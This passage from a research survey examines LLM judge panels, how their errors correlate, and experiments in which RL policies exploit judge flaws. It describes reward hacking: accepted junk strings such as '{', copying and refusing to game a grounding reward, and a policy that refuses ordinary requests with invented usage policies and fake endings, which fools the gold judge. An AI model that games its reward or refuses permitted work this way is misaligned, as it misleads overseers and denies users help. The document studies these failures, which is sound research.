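Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on three datasets and matched it on MNLI, while the panel of Verga and colleagues beat its best member in three tests out of four. Kohli explains the difference by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. That isn't quite accurate, since they list every judge separately, but the choice of comparison does matter. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel was 4.5 points better than that average but only 0.2 points better than the best judge. In both studies, pooling clearly beat a typical judge, but compared with the best judge it made little difference or did harm.

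Developers rarely know in advance which judge is best. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, although the two tasks differ only in the source of their sentences. Haiku was the best of the three small judges on Natural Questions and Command R on TriviaQA. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, three different models led on three sets of pairwise comparisons. Finding the best judge requires human labels for the task, and without them a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of picking a bad one. With labels, a developer should at least check whether the panel beats its best member, because extra judges can lower a panel's accuracy. In Kohli's study, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

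### Larger panels and other kinds of judge

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 judges. The effective number was between 1.97 and 2.23, no higher than with nine judges.

They also argue that marking each verdict right or wrong loses information. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both marked wrong, but a panel that contains both may reflect human opinion better. So they compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share of people who did. By this measure, the 32 judges came as close to the 100 people as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. They estimated that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0. On 1,000 online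 comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was equivalent to about 1.5 people.

This study also confirms the theoretical prediction that noise in the gold score makes judges look more alike than they are. When Li and colleagues used only five of the 100 human labels per item as their reference, another of their measures of effective panel size fell from 4.24 to 3.35 on MNLI. Most datasets have five or fewer labels per item, so correlations measured on them are probably somewhat too high.

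In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues compared juries made of one model sampled several times with juries that mixed different models. On LLMBar, the errors of the repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Estimates of these juries' accuracy that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. Including the measured correlation in the calculation reduced the median gap to 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM. The mixed juries were also less accurate than independence predicts.

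In Kohli's data, errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies (0.39) as between models from the same company (about 0.44). The three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

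Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers, with fast, cheap language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used rubric criteria from seven public benchmarks with human labels. From each of seven test sets with graded scales, they took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident. The three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

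Judges that are all slightly harsh will often give the same wrong grade, so the figure needs a baseline. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at other outputs with the same criterion and the same human grade, and counted how often each judge gave that particular wrong answer. At those rates, 50.3% of the errors would be repeated. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. With Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, 86.5% were repeated, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some of these errors may be defensible. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on outputs with several human raters, 62 were on outputs the raters disagreed about.

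Rao and Callison-Burch also pooled the judges' grades by taking the median. The median was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any of their conditions.

Jev and all three language-model judges gave lower grades than people did on six of the seven graded test sets. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored diagnoses that ten models had written for 300 patient records, and were consistently stricter than groups of medical experts. The judges agreed so closely that taking the median of their scores instead of the mean made no real difference. This is one of the less harmful shared errors, because a constant offset doesn't change a ranking and the researchers could correct it with 300 expert scores. The offset does matter if an output has to reach a fixed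 pass mark.

### Correlated errors and capability

Two larger studies of models in general found that better models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

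Some wrong options are much more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than if they chose at random. But we can compare pairs of models with each other without any baseline. On HELM, the agreement rate was 2.2 points higher for two models from the same company, and 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more and accuracy less, but more accurate models still made more similar errors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

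Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. Their measure compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

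The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, all the good models will choose the same answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's errors when it makes few of them. Question difficulty seems to explain little of the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

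Both studies also show how similarity distorts a single judge's verdicts. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, so a model got credit for making the same mistakes as the judge and lost credit for being right where the judge was wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A panel may not cancel this preference if its members are all similar to one another.

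As models become more capable, each judge in a panel gets better, but the judges also become more alike. The model by Li and Hai in the section on theory illustrates the tradeoff. If each judge is right 90% of the time, a panel of unlimited size is wrong 3.5% of the time when the hidden correlation is 0.5, and 7.6% of the time when it is 0.8. Both error rates are lower than a single judge's 10%, but the higher correlation removes more than half of the benefit. The leaderboard models in these two studies are well behind current ones, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. The models that repeated Jev's errors in autumn 2026 give no sign that it has reversed.

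### Better ways to combine the verdicts

If the judges can't be made independent, a better rule than majority voting might still make up for it. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, for combining doctors' opinions without knowing which doctors were reliable. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional labels. It then estimates how often each judge gives each verdict for each provisional label, and uses these estimates to revise the labels, giving more weight to judges that look reliable. It repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that judges err independently for a given true label. If several judges share a bias, they will agree with one another, and the method will treat that agreement as evidence of reliability and give them more weight.

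Kohli applied this method to the nine judges. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI and rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. The rise closed about 11% of the gap to the accuracy of an independent panel, the best stable result on any dataset. Kohli also tried learning the weights from human labels. Weighting each judge by its accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Another scheme, borrowed from portfolio theory, gave less weight to judges whose errors correlated with the others' and closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

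Newer methods model the dependence between judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that several hidden factors drive the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are shared biases, such as a preference for longer outputs. The method first separates direct links between particular judges from patterns across the whole panel. It then splits those patterns into factors and scores each output by the quality factor alone.

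The table gives the share of correct verdicts for a panel of small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on six datasets. CARE here is the version for yes-or-no and pairwise verdicts.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid–Skene | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
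| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Reddit answers | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

CARE beat majority voting and plain averaging on all six datasets of numerical scores, reducing the error of plain averaging by between 5% and 33%. Zhao and colleagues advertise an error reduction of up to 26.8%, but that compares CARE with majority voting, which is an odd way to combine numbers. On the same dataset, the reduction compared with plain averaging was 9%.

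Afrin and Shihab's theorem that scores alone can't reveal a shared error still applies to CARE. By default, CARE treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality. If a bias moves the judges' scores more than quality does, CARE will keep the bias and discard the quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human labels when this might happen. Methods without labels can do much worse than a simple vote. In the two PKU rows, Dawid–Skene scored about 15 points lower. The version of CARE for numerical scores also fell below the majority vote on the Reddit answers, with 54.3%.

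Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from the physics of magnets. If judge j's vote Jⱼ is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ captures how readily judge j votes "good", and Wⱼₖ how strongly judges j and k tend to do so together. In the fullest version, both can differ between good and bad outputs, so the pattern of agreement itself becomes evidence. Suppose two judges tend to agree on bad outputs and disagree on good ones. If both vote "good" and a third votes "bad", the majority is for "good", but the agreement between the two points the other way.

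With six judges, this method raised accuracy over a majority vote from 80% to 90% at deciding whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 79% on toxicity, and from 60% to 68% at spotting incorrect summaries. Balasubramanian and colleagues' ICML 2026 poster reports similar gains of 6 to 10 points with a larger panel. It also reports stronger links between judges from the same company than between judges from different companies in eight of nine comparisons. The method needs no human labels, but it needs many outputs. It has 21 parameters for each label with six judges, and would have 528 with 32 judges.

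These gains are hard to reconcile with Kohli's 11%. A rise of 10 points on MNLI would close almost half of the 22-point gap. Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limit but didn't test them. The argument for a limit is weaker than the measurement, because the effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, and other rules can do more than average. On MNLI, at least one of the nine judges gave the right label on 94.9% of items. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the pattern of agreement among judges can, in some cases, reveal the true label even when each judge is no better than chance.

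The difference may also lie in the judges. Kohli's nine judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate on MNLI, so a weighting scheme had little difference in accuracy to exploit, whereas Zhao and colleagues used small models that varied widely in size. Kohli's panel did worst against the best single judge, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Balasubramanian and colleagues use as their main comparison. The sensible test would be to run CARE and the Ising model on Kohli's data. Until someone does, the 11% is best taken as a result about the older methods.

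Choosing the members more carefully is another option. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its members' errors more varied. These swaps removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. But Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck.

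### Outputs that nobody optimized

All of these studies used fixed outputs. Some of the test sets, including LLMBar, are tricky, but nobody had searched for outputs that would fool these particular panels, so the correlation of 0.39 applies only to outputs that weren't found by such a search.

Two results suggest that the correlation would be higher for a policy in training. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the language-model judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. A policy trained to maximize one judge's score is likely to produce answers that the judge confidently gets wrong, and those are the errors other judges are most likely to share. Zhao and colleagues also tested their panel on fake answers that had fooled single judges in earlier research. One consisted only of the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted it 67% of the time, even though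 the judges were given the correct answer. CARE never accepted it but accepted the single word "Solution" 37% of the time. These strings were not designed to fool CARE.

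## Experiments with one judge: how training exploits its errors

A judge can wrongly accept a single word such as "Solution" in a test, but a policy can exploit that flaw in training only after it has written the word and been rewarded for it. Researchers study this by optimizing one judge's score while tracking the gold score.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. Human labels for every measurement would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each smaller model and treated the large model's score as the true, or "gold", score.

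The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score's gain over the starting policy. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much optimization improves quality at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

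Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and the gain disappears at d = 4, or about 24 million. On this curve, a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of ten loses very little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and the β term to the other variants of Goodhart's law.

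Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the model's size. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size, so nearly all of the benefit came from a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

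Best-of-n can also fail much more abruptly. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose among the candidates and an exact check supplied the gold score. The gold score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048. On the curve above, going from 512 to 2,048 candidates would erase only about 6% of the gain. A likely reason is that the verifier hugely overrated a few rare answers that only a large enough search finds. When the exact check made the selection instead, the gold score kept rising, to 0.83.

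These curves describe the average effect of all of a judge's errors together. They don't identify the error that a policy will exploit.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted this before training began. They reasoned that reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy already produces it and the judge rewards it. A pattern's propensity is the share of the policy's answers that consist of it. Its false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as correct. Together they give the pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that the starting policy can expect a reward for it:

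exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It answers with only "{" 2% of the time, and the judge accepts this on 69% of problems. It answers with only "Thought process:" 0.5% of the time, and the judge accepts this on 86%. The exposure of each string, meaning the expected number of times the judge accepts it per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.69, or 3.5, for "{" and 256 × 0.005 × 0.86, or 1.1, for "Thought process:". The policy should therefore exploit "{" first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" on more problems. The acceptance rates are those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the 2% and 0.5% are invented.

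To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems with GRPO. Each run used one of seven judges, which compared the policy's answers with a reference. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols, fake system notices and bare claims to be correct. The policy almost never wrote these unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they added examples to its fine-tuning data. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data, and they rotated these percentages between runs so that every kind was tested at all three. They counted a kind as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

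The policy exploited a planted pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. Lyu and colleagues ran six more runs with just two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two factors. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six.

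A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, a verifier fine-tuned from a DeepSeek model, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But the verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

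Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. By that point, each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began. At 3.5 rewards per step, a pattern would need about 85 steps to receive 300 rewards, but in practice it takes fewer because each reward makes the pattern more common.

Once the policy has learned its first exploit, the false-positive rate becomes more important. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above the average of its group. When nearly every answer in a group is "{", the judge accepts about 69% of the group, so only a pattern that it accepts more often, such as "Thought process:" at 86%, can still become more common. In both real runs with this pair, the policy exploited "{" first, and "Thought process:" had replaced it by step 300.

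Blocking an exploit after it appears may therefore do little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the winning pattern and restarted training from the same policy. A different pattern took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

An auditor using this method can measure exposure only for patterns that somebody has thought of. The planted examples made the exploits far more common. In three control runs without planted examples, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps.

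### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge's errors used hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The policy never exploited an error in runs on easy problems, which the starting policy had solved five to seven times, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4.

The explanation lies in how GRPO converts rewards into advantages. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

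√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts two of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.6, compared with only 0.5 if it accepts six. In the experiment, the exploitable judges initially accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore moved the policy about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

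For training to reinforce an exploit, it also has to pass more often than an honest attempt. If a judge accepts 64% of ordinary answers to easy problems, training will make a string that passes 40% of the time rarer. On hard problems, where honest attempts pass about 20% of the time, the same string passes about twice as often as they do. Lyu and colleagues found that a score that takes this comparison into account separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

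*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) reports a small experiment that fits this account, though its reward came from running database queries rather than a model judge. The researchers planted a table of stored answers in each database and taught a policy to read it some of the time. Reinforcement learning then reduced this cheating from 16.9% of test samples to 2.1%. During training, attempts that read the table earned an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the others.

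The evidence that difficulty is the cause isn't conclusive, because the hard and easy problems in the study by Lyu and colleagues also came from somewhat different sources. If difficulty is the cause, the risk is greatest on tasks near the limit of a policy's ability, where a developer usually has the most to gain from training.

### Wrong answers that look right

Newer judges reject most of these crude strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost none of the other strings, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems. Plausible solutions that contain a mistake are much harder to screen out.

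Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this kind of exploit on grade-school word problems. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. Wang asked whether the speed and depth of exploitation depend on the judge's quality or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. A stronger judge usually means a larger gap, so to separate the two, Wang paired two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with a range of judges. Some of the 12 combinations had similar gaps but different judges.

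The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. The second column gives the judge's initial AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column refers to answers written during training.

| Judge | AUC | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Held-out answers accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, early and late |
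|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62%, 100% | 43%, 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68%, 100% | 45%, 99% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60%, 91% | 45%, 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59%, 94% | 27%, 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57%, 91% | 27%, 86% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60%, 88% | 28%, 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47%, 58% | 16%, 47% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but across all 12 combinations, the policy's average accuracy in math never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level. This is worse than the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which optimization helped before it did harm.

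A poor training recipe could have the same result, so Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with true answers, so its failure to improve under the judges may not have been due to them. But the recipe doesn't explain the smaller policy's collapse under the weaker judges, because with true answers it still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps, compared with 2% and 9% under the two weakest judges.

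A developer who watched only the training data might have missed all this, because accuracy on the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of these and found that most of the rise came from the policy becoming less random. It chose its most likely answer more often, but that answer was no more likely to be right than before. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for instance, the smaller policy's accuracy rose by 13 points on randomly sampled answers but by 0.4 points on its most likely answers.

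One of the accepted answers concerns three children who draw pictures. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best in the study, scored this solution 0.82 out of 1. The solution is good apart from the wrong sum and contains no attempt to manipulate the judge. A judge that assesses plausibility without redoing the arithmetic will accept it.

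Better judges were exploited less. Wang measured depth as the increase in the share of wrong answers accepted, divided by the largest increase possible. For the last row of the table, this is (47 − 16)/(100 − 16), or 0.37. Across the 12 combinations, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, though the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge also did better. But size alone did not explain depth, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

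The speed results count against the idea that only the gap matters. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, but it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. But the 12 combinations can't statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap, for either speed or depth. Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, and there were only two policies, so the two explanations make similar predictions for most of the combinations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was about as good at the problems, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

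### Errors that spread to new questions

If a judge accepts "{" or a fluent but careless solution, a policy can exploit that error on any problem. Accepting a false fact is a different kind of error, because the fact answers only one question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared the two kinds of error in 814 training runs. Their policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered trivia questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

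When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question, with little effect on new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. The form of answers did carry over. In all eight runs, judges that gave more credit to long answers produced policies that wrote longer answers to new questions.

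A policy also generalizes when a judge wrongly rejects answers across a whole category of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama policy trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, although none of them had appeared in that training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it still had the knowledge.

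They confirmed the cause by editing verdicts by hand. When they changed only the 12 verdicts on former-state capitals from accepted to rejected, the share of such capitals that the policy refused rose from 5% to 90%. Those 12 were fewer than 2% of the verdicts, since the training set contained 750 questions.

The policy was also more extreme than its judges, turning a moderate bias in their verdicts into something close to a rule. Depending on the judge, Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A developer would have had to check this category to notice, because overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" were about the same as for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

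### When the gold judge is fooled too

Researchers can find these errors in trivia and arithmetic because those tasks have answer keys. For essays and advice, which have none, the gold score often comes from a stronger language model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

Their gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to a broad mix of user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then trained three policies against these smaller judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, as they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

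The gold scores of policies trained on judges without reasoning rose and then fell, while most of these policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their judge. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although with larger judges the gold score peaked higher and fell later.

With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which would usually be taken to mean that the training had worked. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and justified the refusal with a usage policy it had made up to fit the request. It then added text that made the answer appear to have ended and praised the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples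 the researchers inspected.

The gold judge gave these answers high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on them, almost level with OpenAI's o3. That second policy also inserted invented requirements that only its own answer met. The Qwen-based policies did worse on the benchmark.

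Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers would not have predicted any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9. Giving the judge without reasoning a rubric written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the gold judge's score for the policy trained against it still collapsed.

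How the reasoning judges learned seems to have mattered more. When Liu and colleagues trained them without the gold judge's reasoning, agreement was hardly lower for the 4-billion-parameter judge, at 85.1, but the gold score fell as it had with the simpler judges. One explanation is that a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool it also fools the gold judge. Careful judges may also rule out the easy exploits, leaving only those good enough to fool stronger models. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

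A rising gold score is weak evidence of quality if the gold judge is a language model that makes the same mistakes as the training judge. The benchmark doesn't provide an independent check either, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem only because their experiment defined quality as whatever the large reward model preferred.

Developers do use stronger judges for this purpose. *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on an agent for long documents, reports frequent reward hacking of the judge in early training runs. It therefore uses Qwen3-14B as the training judge but a much larger Qwen3 model for evaluation. This guards against quirks of the smaller model, but probably less well against errors common to the whole family. The paper also screens answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, which doesn't depend entirely on the judges'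 verdicts.

### Penalties that move the problem

Developers often try to prevent exploitation by adding a penalty to the reward, most commonly for KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent reward hacking.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, followed what policies do when a penalty blocks one exploit. They studied systems that retrieve passages and then write an answer from them. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, as determined by a language model trained for such checks. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, the reward is

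reward = support rate of own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

Suppose the passages support 96% of the sentences the policy copies and 85% of the sentences it writes itself. An answer that copies half of its sentences then gets an average reward of 0.905, and one that copies all of them gets 0.96. The policy can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without becoming any more reliable in what it writes itself.

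The table shows Pham and colleagues' results from training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. Empty sentences are those that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how well the answers match the reference answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
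| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO almost doubled the copying and cut the answers to 14 words. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the policy wrote shorter and emptier answers and refused more than twice as often. A direct penalty on copying reduced it, but led the policy to decline most questions. All three versions raised the reward, but their answers matched the references less well than before training.

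This Goodhart failure comes mainly from what the reward counts, rather than from judging errors. In human labels on another dataset, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences that models wrote themselves. A more accurate checker, or a panel of them, would therefore reward copying too.

Pham and colleagues' version gives credit only to sentences that the policy wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. It also compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, according to a judge that had no part in training, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two other model judges compared whole answers and rated those from the trained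 models about as highly as those from the untrained models.

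## Experiments with several judges: how much a panel reduces the exploitation

Many exploits depend on one judge's particular errors, and a second judge without those errors would score the exploit lower. But a panel can't fix a reward that counts the wrong things, such as copied sentences. Its protection also depends on how hard the policy optimizes. The mildest tests pick the best of a few dozen answers, and the harshest train a policy for far longer than a developer normally would.

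### Selecting from many answers

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models instead of one. The gold judge, a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences, again labeled the training data. The five small models started from the same pretrained model and used the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

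The panel's score was either the mean of the judges' scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the judges. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the panels raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, but the gold score still fell at high n when the panel used the mean. It didn't fall under the other two rules. Panels of four and five judges did about equally well, and noticeably better than panels of three.

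Noisy labels probably made the panel more useful by making the judges differ more. In the reinforcement learning runs, the judges disagreed far more when their training labels were noisy. Reward models that partly memorize random labeling mistakes do so differently from one another, so averaging their scores can remove some of the resulting errors.

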